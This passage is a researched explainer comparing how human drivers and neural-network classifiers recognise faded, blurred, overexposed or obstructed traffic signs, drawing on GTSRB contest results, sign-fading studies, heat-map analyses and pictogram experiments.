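# How image classifiers and people recognise degraded traffic signs

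## How road signs carry their meaning and what damage removes

Traffic-sign recognition means identifying a road sign's type from its appearance. Drivers do it by eye, and many cars now do it with a camera and a neural network, a program that engineers fit to example images instead of writing rule by rule. Both usually recognise a clean sign in good light. They make more mistakes when signs are faded, dirty or badly photographed, and researchers can learn from those mistakes. Damage removes some of a sign's visual features and leaves others, so a driver or program that still names the sign correctly must be using a feature that survived or guessing well.

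An American stop sign that has faded almost to white in the sun has lost its red and most of the contrast between its background and its white letters, but it still has eight sides. The word STOP may be readable from close up if a trace of pink still separates the letters from the background. A driver who knows that only stop signs are octagonal can still stop. A neural network's answer is harder to predict because it depends on which cues the network learned to use in training, where a cue is any visible property that helps to distinguish one type of sign from another. The network may have learned to use the outline, the red, the letters or some mixture of these.

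### The cues in a sign

In *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning*, Kim, Henson and colleagues (2020) listed these cues to help people label sign photographs for the car-parts maker Bosch. The list covers plate shape, colour, printed icons and text. It includes 11 plate shapes, 11 colours that can appear in the background, border or foreground, and nine other printed shapes, such as arrows, circles and diagonal lines. "Pictogram" refers to the symbol or number inside the border.

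Most signs convey their meaning in more than one way. A stop sign has an octagonal shape, a red background and the word "STOP", and when the sign is undamaged, any one of these would almost be enough to identify it. Some of this redundancy is official policy. According to a sign maintenance guide from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the national sign manual requires signs to show the same shape and a similar colour by day and by night.

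The useful cue differs from class to class. The octagon alone identifies a stop sign. German speed limit signs are all round with a red ring, so outline and colour narrow the choice to a family of signs, and only the digits show which limit applies. A 30 and an 80 differ only in the left side of one digit. Triangular warning signs also share an outline and colour, so only their pictograms tell them apart.

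Kim and colleagues' database gives a rough measure of how much coarse cues narrow the choice. When a person enters a sign's visible attributes, the catalogue shrinks from 845 signs to about nine candidates on average. That rules out almost 99% of the alternatives but doesn't identify the sign. Telling the remaining candidates apart presumably requires detail that categories like "animal" or "vehicle" are too broad to capture.

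In the same project, online workers described clean drawings of signs. They were right 98% of the time on most questions about shape, icons and text. A few mislabelled colours such as yellow and orange, possibly because of their screens.

### What each kind of damage removes

| Damage | Mainly removes | Usually leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Bleaching (sunlight and age) | Colour; contrast between pictogram or text and background | The plate's outline |
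| Overexposure (too much light in the camera) | Colour; pale detail; sometimes the plate's edge against a bright sky | Dark pictograms, unless the exposure is extreme |
| Dirt | Colour and pictogram, in patches | Most of the outline |
| Occlusion (something in front of the sign) | Whatever lies behind the obstacle, outline included | Everything else, undisturbed |
| Blur | Digits, letters, small symbols | Colour; rough outline |
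| Low resolution | Fine detail, then corners | Colour; very rough outline |

Bleached and overexposed signs can look similar in pictures. Bleaching fades only the sign, so a pale octagon still stands out against dark trees. Overexposure, which affected the image of one right-of-way sign in a well-known German test set, happens in the camera and washes out the surroundings too. Where a camera pixel has reached its maximum in red, green and blue, no later processing can recover the original colour.

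According to an FHWA report on sign upkeep, a bleached sign lacks a distinguishing feature, and its legend (the words or symbols) contrasts less with the background. The report mentions stop signs in particular, whose faded red may make them harder to find and read even in daytime.

*Feature Extraction to Detect Degradation of Road Signs Used in Automated Driving* (Lupu, 2025) groups graffiti, dirt, obstruction and worn paint as damage that mainly affects colour. This description fits fading better than obstruction, because a branch in front of a sign can hide three corners of an octagon without weakening the red that is still visible.

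Viewing conditions can have some of the same effects as damage. Hong (2005) pointed out in *Traffic sign recognition based on human visual perception* that an oblique view distorts a sign's shape, and that shadow and overall brightness shift its colours. *Traffic Sign Characteristics for Machine Vision Safety Benefits* identifies rain, fog and dew as other conditions that affect legibility.

In the table, the outline is the cue that survives most often, but its survival depends on the sign's shape and its size in the image. A stop sign's outline survives only at close range. The corners of a regular octagon are about 8% further from its centre than the midpoints of its sides (the ratio is 1/cos 22.5°, or 1.08). In an image of a sign 30 pixels wide, each corner therefore extends just over one pixel beyond a circle of the same width, so a slight blur turns the octagon into a disc. The corners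 of an equilateral triangle are twice as far from its centre as the midpoints of its sides, so a yield sign keeps its outline through much heavier blur.

### How fast signs fade and how drivers cope

Most measurements of ageing signs concern retroreflectivity, a sign's ability to reflect headlight beams back towards the car so that the driver can read it at night. Researchers have paid less attention to colour in daylight.

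*Sign Retroreflectivity Study* (Bischoff and Bullock, 2002) covered more than 2,200 signs in Indiana, about 500 of them already out of service. The team took three readings on each colour of each sign, wiped the sign, and took three more. They concluded that white and yellow signs could safely stay up for 12 years if they had no visible defects, but that red signs should come down after ten because the red has faded too much by then. They expected over 98% of the state's signs to exceed the minimum reflectivity then under discussion. A stop sign bleached nearly white is therefore probably rare on a well-kept state highway. It is more likely on local roads, where earlier surveys reviewed in the study found signs staying up longer, often with no replacement programme.

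Fading red ink complicates the measurements. The ink on these signs covers white reflective sheeting, which shows through and returns more light as the ink fades. The sign therefore gets brighter at night while its legend gets harder to read, and a meter pointed only at the red could give an excellent reading for a failing sign.

For this reason, US guidance sets a minimum ratio as well as a minimum for each colour. According to an FHWA explainer, the white of a stop sign must measure at least 35 candelas per lux per square metre and the red at least 7, and the white must measure at least three times as much as the red. Suppose the white of an old sign measures 250 and the red has risen to 100 as it faded. Both colours are well above their minimums, but the sign fails because the ratio is only 2.5 to 1.

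An earlier proposal had asked for 4 to 1, but Bischoff and Bullock cite evidence against needing that much contrast. A 1999 study found that signs at or slightly under 4 to 1 had more than adequate contrast by day and night, and participants in a Texas trial rated a stop sign acceptable overall although it measured below the limit. People therefore seem to tolerate a fair amount of fading. But they were judging whether a sign was good enough, with no doubt about what it was, so these findings don't show how far a sign can fade before someone misreads it.

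European estimates of sign life are longer and are also based on reflected light. Dalarna University's *New research on road sign visibility paving the way towards safer traffic* reports median lives in Sweden from 16 years for red signs to 45 for yellow, and shorter lives in Croatia. Individual signs vary a lot around these medians, so two stop signs of the same age may have weathered quite differently. In *An Analysis of the Factors Influencing the Retroreflectivity Performance of In-Service Road...* (2022), a statistical model explained 95% of the variation among small samples of sheeting on one Danish rooftop, but only 50% among signs on Swedish roads.

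European rules set a permitted region for each sign colour on a chromaticity diagram, which maps colours without regard to brightness. A sign whose colour has drifted out of its region no longer complies, but it is harder to predict when that will happen. The Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) tried to model colour fading alongside retroreflectivity and concluded that it needed more complete data collected over a longer period. The evidence suggests that red fades early, after roughly ten years or more, but it isn't enough to establish precisely what a typical ten-year-old stop sign looks like. Experimenters who simulate fading in sign images therefore have to choose the amount largely by judgement.

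Studies of drivers give indirect evidence about damaged signs. In one FHWA project, researchers assessed the daytime visibility and comprehension of all 85 symbols in the national manual, then tested 18 of them, ranging from best to worst, for glance legibility, reaction time and conspicuity. In a second phase, they passed digitised signs through filters that imitate older drivers' loss of contrast sensitivity, an effect roughly like fading. Bischoff and Bullock describe another FHWA field study in which people recognised most signs at lower reflectivity than the agency's model had predicted they would need. Older participants had more trouble with the complicated signs, which fits the idea that fine pictograms become unreadable before outlines do.

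Lupu asked licensed drivers to rate how deteriorated a set of artificially damaged signs looked. Of four candidate formulas, the one that came closest to their ratings calculated the share of the sign's area whose colour no longer matched any colour in a clean copy. This formula measures visible damage, but a sign that looks badly damaged can still be unmistakable.

### Classifiers, detectors and what they work from

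Engineers chose the cues that older sign-recognition programs used, so those cues can be found in the program's design. Gao, Podladchikova and colleagues (2006), in *Recognition of traffic signs based on their colour and shape features extracted*, used one model of human vision to pick out sign colours and another to extract shape, and reached recognition rates of up to 95% on 98 British signs. A neural network's design doesn't specify its cues, so researchers have to infer them from the network's behaviour.

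A classifier assigns an image, in this field usually a cropped picture of a single sign, to one of a fixed set of classes. During training, software shows the classifier many labelled images and adjusts its internal numbers to raise the score of the correct class. Researchers then count its correct answers on images that were not used in training. The standard collection is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), with more than 50,000 photographs in 43 classes. An ordinary classifier always returns one of its classes, however little of the sign is left, whereas a person can decline to answer unless the experiment forbids it.

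Unlike a classifier, a detector has to find the sign in a whole scene, and it often names the type as well. A car's detector may miss a bleached stop sign, and a test on cropped images can't reveal this because whoever cropped them has already found the sign.

Two network designs come up repeatedly. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small learned filters across the whole image and combines their outputs layer by layer, so it connects information from opposite corners of an octagon only in the later layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer.

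A sign has both global and local shape. Global shape is the overall form, such as the octagon of a stop sign. Local shape means short pieces of contour, such as one corner or one stroke of a letter, regardless of the overall form they belong to. A network could do well on stop signs by responding to several blunt corners anywhere in the image, without detecting that they form an octagon.

Texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or rust. Researchers have long disputed whether networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, a debate that began with photographs of animals and everyday objects. Road signs are an unusual test case because a flat printed plate has hardly any texture when it is new. Rust, cracks and spattered mud add texture, so damage can introduce a misleading cue as well as remove a helpful one.

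### What an error can show

Bleaching a stop sign removes its red colour and makes its letters illegible. If a classifier recognises clean stop signs but fails on a bleached one, it may have relied on the colour, the letters or both, and we can't tell which from this failure alone.

Separating these possibilities requires images that each lack a single cue. A greyscale copy of a clean stop sign has no red, but its white letters still stand out clearly against the dark grey. A copy with the letters painted over in red keeps the colour but loses the word. If the classifier recognises the greyscale copy but not the painted one, it was relying on the letters. Natural damage seldom removes only one cue, so a photograph of a real faded sign is good evidence of a problem but doesn't reliably show its cause.

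The same failure could also be due to distribution shift, a difference between the training images and the test images. A network trained on very few bleached signs may misclassify one because the whole image is unfamiliar, even though a cue it can normally use is still there. The greyscale copy may be misclassified for the same reason if all the training images were in colour. Correct answers are easier to interpret, because a classifier that reliably names stop signs with no red in them does not need the red.

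Some wrong answers are also more informative than others. If a classifier labels a blurred 30 sign as an 80, it has recognised a speed limit but misread the digit, so it was probably still using the outline or the red ring. If it labels a bleached stop sign as a speed limit, either the octagon had little influence on the answer or the image was too small to show the corners clearly.

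## People and classifiers tested on the same photographs of signs

Errors are easiest to compare when people and programs classify the same photographs, because differences in the images then can't explain differences in the errors. The best-known comparison on real signs comes from the 2011 contest that produced GTSRB. The organisers, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, published the full results in *Man vs. Computer* in 2012. Classifiers have improved since then, but the contest is still useful because the organisers tested people on every image and described the mistakes in detail.

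### How the contest worked

The team drove around Germany in March, October and November 2010 and recorded about ten hours of daytime video. As the car approached a sign, the camera filmed it many times, first small and distant, then large and often blurred by motion. The team kept 30 evenly spaced frames of each sign, and dropped signs with fewer than 30 frames and classes with fewer than nine signs. That left 51,840 cropped images of more than 1,700 physical signs. The signs in these images range from 15 to about 220 pixels across.

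According to Stallkamp and colleagues, most of the poor images resulted from recording problems such as low resolution, low contrast, motion blur or reflections. The signs were not chosen for being damaged, so the contest tested recognition of degraded photographs more than recognition of degraded signs.

A quarter of the images went into the final test set. The organisers kept all frames of a sign together when they divided the data, so a classifier could not score well by memorising particular signs in training. The test set has 12,630 images of only 421 physical signs, with 30 frames of each. Frames of one sign share its damage and much of its background, so errors tend to cluster by sign, and a small difference in score may reflect only one or two signs.

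The organisers measured human performance in two experiments. In the first, 32 people each classified about 400 randomly chosen test images, so that every image received exactly one human answer. The pooled answers give the "average person" in the results. In the second, eight people classified the same 500 images from outside the test set, and the most accurate of them then classified all 12,630 test images over several sessions. The "best person" is therefore the best of eight, with some practice, and other people might do better.

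Each image appeared on screen in three versions: the original, an enlarged copy, and an enlarged copy with stronger contrast. The person then clicked a button to choose a class. The extra copies made small, dark and low-contrast signs easier to read. Drivers don't have this help, but they see the sign get larger as they approach and know what kind of road it is on.

The winning program, from the Swiss research institute IDSIA, was a committee of 25 CNNs that averaged their outputs. Each network took a colour image scaled to 48 by 48 pixels. The team trained the networks on the original images and on copies with four contrast adjustments. Ciresan, Meier and colleagues wrote in *Multi-column deep neural network for traffic sign classification* that combining such networks made the system insensitive to variations in contrast and illumination.

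Another entry, described by Sermanet and LeCun (2011) in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*, used greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels in the final round. The network passed features from an early layer straight to the final classifying stage, alongside those from a later layer, so that the classifier could use both local detail and larger shapes.

### Who made which mistakes

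The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The error counts in the second row follow from the overall scores.

| Sign group | CNN committee | Best person | Average person | Greyscale CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 99.46 | 99.22 | 98.84 | 98.31 |
| Errors in 12,630 images | about 68 | about 99 | about 147 | about 213 |
| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.32 | 97.63 | 98.61 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.93 | 99.87 |
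| End of restriction | 99.72 | 98.89 | 98.89 | 94.44 |
| Mandatory (blue) | 99.89 | 100.00 | 99.72 | 97.18 |
| Danger (triangles) | 99.07 | 99.21 | 98.67 | 98.03 |
| Unique designs | 99.22 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.63 |

The committee classified about 30 more images correctly than the best person, and the set contains 30 images of each physical sign. Stallkamp and colleagues found the difference statistically significant (p = 0.014) with McNemar's test, which compares the two on the images that only one of them got right. But the test treats every image as independent, and the 30 frames from one approach to a sign are not. If the committee had misclassified every frame of one more sign, the two would have tied. The committee and a practised, careful person therefore seem roughly level.

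Later accounts often made the committee's lead over people sound larger. Ciresan et al. (2012), in *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, wrote that their method "outperforms humans by a factor of two". This is true of the average person, who made 147 errors to the committee's 68, but the committee made only about a third fewer errors than the best person. *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (2015) gives 98.84% as the best human performance, but that figure is the average.

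The committee's overall lead also depends on speed limit signs. These make up a third of the dataset, so the percentages in the table mean the committee made about 22 errors on them and the best person about 70. On all other signs combined, the best person made about 29 errors and the committee about 46. The person's advantage was largest on the unique designs, while the committee did slightly better on other prohibition signs and end-of-restriction signs.

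When people or the committee got a speed limit or a danger sign wrong, they mostly chose another sign from the same group, getting the general form right but the number or pictogram wrong. People sometimes mistook the exclamation mark of the general danger sign for a traffic light, or a winding road for a leaping deer. The dark areas in each pair have a similar layout, and little other detail is visible at low resolution.

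The greyscale network's errors followed a different pattern, with its worst results on the end-of-restriction signs, which are pale discs with dark diagonal bars and no red ring. Two simpler programs in the contest also did worst on this group, scoring 87.5% and 85.8%. They recorded the direction and strength of edges but not which colours lay on either side. None of the three programs recorded colour, and these signs differ from other round signs partly by having no red. The committee and the people scored about 99% on them.

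This is probably the best evidence in the contest data that colour was useful, but it is weak. The symbols on these signs are pale grey, and their low contrast could cause the same errors. The group is also small. Judging by its percentages, it appears to contain 360 images of a dozen physical signs.

On the blue mandatory signs, the greyscale network scored 97.2% and the committee 99.9%. This gap is weak evidence that the blue was important, because one of the two edge-based programs, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), scored 99.3% without using the colour.

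### Small signs and very close ones

People and programs both did worst on the smallest images, where digits and pictograms blur together. Human accuracy rose steadily with image size. The best person made no mistakes on signs larger than 45 pixels, and the average person made none above 75 pixels. The programs improved at first but got worse again on very close signs, where motion often smeared the picture or produced a second, shifted copy of the sign.

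This may be partly because the programs could not use the extra detail. The committee shrank every sign to 48 by 48 pixels, which discarded about nine tenths of the pixels in a sign 150 pixels across. The dataset also has few very large images, and one badly filmed sign can lower the score for a whole size range. Even so, people evidently coped with blur and ghosting once the sign was big enough, but still struggled when the image had lost fine detail.

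### The overexposed right-of-way sign

A single physical sign, a yellow diamond that gives drivers the right of way, caused more than 15% of the committee's errors, or at least 11 images. The committee recognised the sign in about half of its frames but failed in those so overexposed that the yellow centre was mostly lost. People averaged 100% on unique designs, so everyone shown one of these frames named the sign correctly. Stallkamp and colleagues attribute this success to the sign's unique shape.

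The committee may have recognised the sign by its yellow colour, and people by its outline. There is some support for this reading, because the committee could recognise the same sign in better-exposed frames, so neither an odd design nor an unusual location can explain the failures.

But overexposure also removed the edge between the yellow centre and the white border, because the yellow turned white. The outer edge may have faded too. A network that relied on shape alone could therefore have failed on the same frames. Testing on greyscale copies of well-exposed frames would separate the two explanations, but the contest included no such test.

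The greyscale network gives some evidence against the colour explanation. It classified 98.31% of all images and 98.63% of the unique designs correctly, so a network can recognise nearly all of these signs without colour. This doesn't show whether the committee relied on colour, because a network trained on colour images may come to depend on it even where the outline would be enough. The gap between the two entries doesn't measure the value of colour either, because the committee used larger images and 25 networks, while the other team used one.

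Ciresan and colleagues used contrast adjustments to train their networks for varied contrast and lighting, but overexposure still produced the largest cluster of errors. This is probably because no contrast adjustment can restore detail once the camera has recorded everything as white. The same limit applied to the contrast-enhanced copies that people saw, although these may have brought out a faint outline. Distribution shift could also explain the errors, if the training images included few right-of-way signs this pale.

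This evidence comes from one sign out of 421. It shows that overexposure can make a strong classifier misread a sign that people recognise easily. The classifier may have relied on colour, but this case doesn't prove it. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer, give more direct evidence of what it relies on.

The committee also misclassified a few signs partly hidden by reflections or graffiti, and two images in which a labelling mistake had left the sign off-centre. People found these easy too. Only the errors on the off-centre images have an obvious cause, since the committee used just the marked region and would have received a badly placed crop.

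### Scores since the contest

Later networks have removed most of the remaining errors. A CNN with three spatial transformers leads the public leaderboard, GTSRB's *Results*, with 99.71% accuracy, or about 37 errors. Spatial transformers are modules that learn to shift, rotate and rescale the image before the network classifies it. The leaderboard's only human entry is still the average of 98.84% from the original experiment.

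Some papers give even higher figures. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Visual Recognition Study Based on Full-Reference Image Quality Assessment Algorithms*, cite 99.94% accuracy for a CNN that Shustanov and Yakimov trained in 2017, but add that it needed further work to cope with real road video. If the figure refers to the official GTSRB test images, the network made about eight mistakes. Dividing the images at random instead puts frames of the same sign into both training and testing, which raises the score. Very small networks also do well. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) gives 98.13% for one with fewer than a million parameters, close to the greyscale entry of 2011.

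GTSRB is still used for harder tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes the dataset as a challenge "for both humans and models" and uses it to test networks whose internal values are restricted to plus or minus one. Ordinary classifiers trained on German signs, though, have little room left to improve, and a difference of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy is about 13 images.

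Classifiers score lower when their training images come from other countries. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, combined many collections into one of more than a million images in 454 categories. They then trained 19 models without the German images and tested them on GTSRB, where the models scored between 90% and 95%. Some of the drop may come from the longer list of categories, but the result suggests that a 99% score depends partly on training on the same country's signs, filmed in the same way.

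### Signs in shade and behind leaves

GTSRB has few heavily obstructed signs, so Soza and Lu, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, photographed some for a course report, *Proficiency of Machine-Vision Systems in Identifying Road Signs in Non-Optimal Conditions*. In the suburbs of Cambridge, they took 64 photographs of signs partly covered by shadows, branches or other obstacles. The photographs show only 12 different signs, and almost half are of pedestrian crossing signs.

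Forty-seven people recruited through MIT mailing lists each saw a whole street scene for 500 milliseconds and then chose from 17 sign types. They were right 92.9% of the time. The few images that many people got wrong showed signs that were both far away and behind branches, while distance or branches alone caused few errors.

The machine used a detector to find and crop the sign, then a small CNN to classify the crop at 32 by 32 pixels. An earlier research team had trained this CNN on American signs, with extra training against misleading shadows. The detector found only 72% of the signs, and the CNN classified 88.9% of those correctly, so the machine alone got about 64% right. Soza and Lu then cropped the missed signs by hand. The CNN recognised all of them, which raised its accuracy across all the signs to about 92%.

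The students describe that figure as on par with people, but the classifier had help finding the sign, whereas people had to find it and name it within half a second. A fairer comparison is the complete task, on which people scored 92.9% and the classifier 64%.

When the signs were cropped by hand, the classifier correctly identified every one that the detector had missed. The leaves and shadows had therefore not destroyed the cues it needed, and the difficulty with these images was in finding the sign. It is less clear that the obstruction caused this difficulty. The students had trained their detectors on only about 400 images each, mostly taken from cars, and then tested them on photographs taken on foot, at different angles and distances. Some of the missed signs filled much of the picture, so poor visibility is unlikely to explain those misses. The students also excluded nine of the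 64 images from the comparison because the classifier had not been trained on that type of sign.

People's scores depend heavily on how the test is set up. In *Man vs. Computer* the average person scored 98.84% with enlarged images. The 118 participants in *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) studied a legend before classifying images of signs, and those who saw standard designs averaged 94%. This difference is larger than the gap between the committee and the best person, so a claim that a program has reached "human level" means little without a description of how the people were tested.

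### Recent comparisons with vision-language models

The newest direct comparison involves vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025), people and models viewed simulated street scenes with a sign 10 to 50 metres away and picked the sign from five options, such as a stop sign or a 30 speed limit sign. People were right 82.6% of the time. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 86.4% and the much larger InternVL3-78B scored 82.8%, but the weakest small model scored only 51.6%.

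The human score comes from 23 people who each answered one sign question at each of five distances, for a total of 115 answers. Its margin of error is around seven percentage points, so it is indistinguishable from the scores of the best models. The sign task was unusual in this respect. When asked which way a simulated pedestrian was walking, people scored 97.1% and InternVL3-78B scored 54.0%, barely better than chance. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger.

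Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models did well on signs because they are good at reading printed text. The simulated signs were distant but otherwise clean, so if this explanation is right, the models may not do as well on a bleached stop sign with illegible letters.

People also rely heavily on the word STOP. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), 121 people looked at images that included computer-generated variations on a stop sign. When the variation kept the word, 68% said it showed a real stop sign. The paper concludes that text is the main cue for people. The figure does not establish this, because almost a third of participants did not say the sign was real despite the word, and the result does not show how people recognise a sign without legible text. People in the GTSRB experiment had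 no trouble with German right-of-way signs, which carry no text.

Larger tests of recent models on poor images mostly lack a human comparison. Zhao and colleagues tested models separately on signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, the size at which people in the GTSRB contest also struggled. Every model did worse on these than on the full test set. ResNet50, a standard CNN, fell from 92.6% to 87.7%. CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions before being trained on signs, fell only from 95.3% to 93.1%.

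Zhao and colleagues credit CLIP's knowledge of language with filling in the missing detail, but their other results make this doubtful as a general explanation. Two of the other models trained with language, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, scored about 89% on the small signs, below several ordinary CNNs. CLIP may have learned better visual features from the very large collection of pictures it was trained on.

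Studies that include people often test very few of them. Wu and colleagues had a program judge the legibility of Chinese sign text under 1,092 combinations of letter height, stroke weight and distance. They checked 20 of these with five people and found the judgements largely consistent. Far more human data exist for everyday objects than for road signs. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), which used images of everyday objects, had 7,718 participants.

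*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) comes closest to the half-hidden signs of the MIT report. In its test, vision-language models describe 30 British signs at seven levels of visibility, from fully visible down to 10%. Two of its authors, who knew what each sign was, wrote the reference descriptions in advance. These descriptions can be used to mark a model's answers right or wrong, but they don't measure how well people identify a sign when only a tenth of it is visible.

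## Which parts of a sign drive a classifier's answer

A classifier that identifies 99% of German signs correctly could be relying on the digits, the red ring or even the trees behind the pole, and researchers can't tell which from its accuracy. They investigate this in two main ways. One is to compute a heat map of how much each region of the image influences the answer. The other is to make artificial signs whose outline, colour and symbol vary independently, so that researchers can separately test cues that always occur together on real roads.

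### What heat maps and artificial signs can miss

Many heat maps come from hiding random parts of a photograph, running the classifier on each altered copy and recording its confidence, the score between 0 and 1 that it gives to a particular class. If confidence in "stop sign" drops whenever a patch covers the letters, the letters get a high value on the heat map. Other methods work backwards from the classifier's answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the winning class's score among the units in the network's last layer according to how much each contributed, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on down to the pixels.

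A heat map shows where the influential pixels are, but it usually doesn't show which of their properties mattered. A bright rim around a stop sign could mean that the network responded to the red, the corners or the edge between the sign and the trees. If the octagon and the word STOP are each enough for a correct answer, covering either one alone with a patch may barely change the confidence, so both will seem unimportant. The patch also adds something to the picture, which may itself cause an error.

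Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, cite a study in which some methods that work backward through the network produced nearly the same heat map whatever the network had learned, because they in effect traced the edges in the picture. This is a particular concern for road signs, whose pictograms are full of sharp edges.

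With artificial signs, the experimenter knows exactly which cue has changed. Their weakness is distribution shift, because no network has been trained on photographs of real roads that include a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

### Heat maps that separate colour from detail

Hatakeyama and colleagues adapted the covering method to colour. They covered about half of a sign's image with randomly placed patches of red, green, blue, white or black, and ran the classifier on 8,000 of these copies. This gives five heat maps per image, one for each patch colour. If covering a spot lowers the classifier's confidence whatever the patch colour, the detail there matters and its colour probably doesn't. If a red patch lowers confidence there but a blue one doesn't, the colour matters.

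The team trained two standard CNNs on GTSRB. On a blue sign with a white arrow, patches of any colour over the arrow lowered the confidence, while green and blue patches near the rim raised it. The network apparently used both the arrow's shape and the bluish area around it. For another sign, the five maps were similar, which suggests that colour made little difference. How much the classifier relies on colour therefore seems to vary from sign to sign.

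One of the examples bears on the overexposed right-of-way sign from the GTSRB contest. It is a photograph of the same type of sign, which the network misread as "no vehicles", a white disc with a red ring. The centre of the sign looks white, possibly because of overexposure. Patches of any colour except white over the centre made "no vehicles" less likely, and a red patch there made the correct answer much more likely. (Yellow, the true colour, was not among the five.)

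The missing colour therefore seems to have caused the error, at least in part. A patch also restores an edge between the centre and the white border, which may have helped. But an edge alone should have helped with any dark colour, and Hatakeyama and colleagues report the strong gain for red in particular. The result comes from a single photograph, and the network is not the one that won the contest.

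They also measured how quickly a classifier lost the correct answer as they covered pixels, starting with the most influential. For a ResNet-50 trained on signs, average confidence was 0.063 when they used maps that ignored colour, and 0.020 when they covered each pixel with the colour that did most harm. For a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, the figures were 0.105 and 0.098, so choosing the colour made little difference.

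Sign classifiers thus seem more sensitive to colour than classifiers of everyday objects. But painting part of a red sign blue adds a false cue as well as removing a true one, so a network misled by the wrong colour does not necessarily need the correct colour to recognise a sign. The greyscale entry in the GTSRB contest classified signs without colour.

### Austrian and German pictograms

The largest of these studies is *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021). A designer had proposed new pictograms for Austria that should be easier for people to read, and the study examined whether machines could read them too. It covered 24 types of sign with red borders, 18 of them round prohibitions and six triangular warnings. For each type, it compared the current Austrian, proposed Austrian and German designs. Four of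 the types don't exist in Germany, so the team improvised German versions.

The researchers took 14 photographs of signs on Austrian highways and digitally replaced the pictogram in each, leaving the plate, border and background unchanged. They then added a disturbance such as noise, blur or rain and reduced the resolution to imitate distance. Every image exists in all three pictogram designs with the same disturbance, down to the individual streaks of rain, so any difference in accuracy between designs must come from the pictograms. They generated 756,000 images in total and trained 108 models, using two CNN architectures.

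The three designs were equally readable. Models classified about 99% of images correctly when tested on the design they had trained on, and none of the small differences between designs was statistically significant. Accuracy dropped steeply on designs the models had not seen. The table gives the accuracy of the better of the two CNNs.

| Design used in training | Current Austrian | Proposed Austrian | German |
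|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.89 | 80.18 | 83.94 |
| Proposed Austrian | – | 98.68 | 75.33 |
| German | 82.03 | 77.35 | 98.85 |
| Current Austrian and German | 98.67 | 85.48 | 98.71 |
| All three | 98.48 | 98.30 | 98.51 |

Heavy pixelation reduced accuracy less than a change in the sign's design did. When the team trained separate models for each resolution, accuracy on the familiar design was about 99.6% at the mildest pixelation and about 95% at the harshest. An unfamiliar design lowered accuracy by 15 to 23 percentage points. The comparison isn't quite even, because the team tested each of those models at the resolution it had trained on.

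A few signs account for much of the drop. Models trained on German signs recognised only 1% of the current Austrian signs that ban trucks with trailers, and often classified them as the sign that bans all trucks. Models trained on both current designs still failed on some signs of the proposed design, labelling 93% of the new signs warning of children as "cyclists crossing" and half of the new "no motorcycles" signs as "no trucks".

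Maletzky and colleagues expect that a person who knows Austrian signs would understand German ones at once. That seems right, but they didn't test any people. A network can handle several designs, since training on all three brought accuracy above 98% on each. The models that failed hadn't learned anything about motorcycles that would carry over from one drawing to another.

For each sign, the team averaged the LRP heat maps of all correctly classified test images. The classifier relied mostly on the pictogram, often on only part of it, and the border mattered for only some signs. One of these was the round sign that bans bicycles. Its pictogram resembles the one on the triangular sign that warns of cyclists, so the outline helps to tell them apart.

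On the sign that warns of a driver going the wrong way, nearly all the influence came from two cars at the bottom. The car and the arrow above them had almost none, because the lower cars were enough to distinguish this sign from the other 23. The arrow has sharp edges too, so its small influence makes it less likely that the maps merely trace edges. Mud over the lower cars might make the classifier's answer wrong, even if the same amount over the upper car might leave it unchanged. Someone looking at the sign would have little reason to expect this difference.

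Thin lines had little influence on the classifiers' answers. In the current Austrian warning of a pedestrian crossing, the stripes on the road are thin and soon vanish at low resolution, and the heat maps show more weight on the walking figure. In the other two designs, the stripes are bolder and receive much of the weight. Models trained on the current Austrian design recognised only 70% of the proposed pedestrian-crossing signs and 29% of the proposed cyclist-crossing signs. Maletzky and colleagues suggest the different treatment of the stripes as one cause, but warn that heat maps can't establish why a model fails. They made the maps only from correct answers, so the maps don't show which parts of the sign influenced the errors.

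The low weight on the border doesn't prove that the outline had no effect. The paper lists the six most frequent errors that models trained on both current designs made on the proposed one. In all six, the model replaced a round sign with another round sign or a triangle with another triangle, which is also how most confusions in the GTSRB contest went. The outline may well have ruled out the other group without standing out in the maps. (Similarities between the pictograms could also explain some of these errors.)

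The study provides little evidence about colour, because all 24 signs have a red border. It uses a very large number of images, but the test images come from only two photographed signs, one round and one triangular.

### Signs with mismatched shape, colour and symbol

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, built a set of 7,227 small images that mix the shapes, colours and symbols of GTSRB signs. Each image combines one of five outlines, one of five colour schemes and a symbol, on a random background. The set includes blue, diamond-shaped stop signs and yellow triangles showing a limit of 100 km/h. The mixing is needed because the octagon and the word STOP always appear together in realistic pictures, so a program being trained to spot octagons could learn to spot the word instead.

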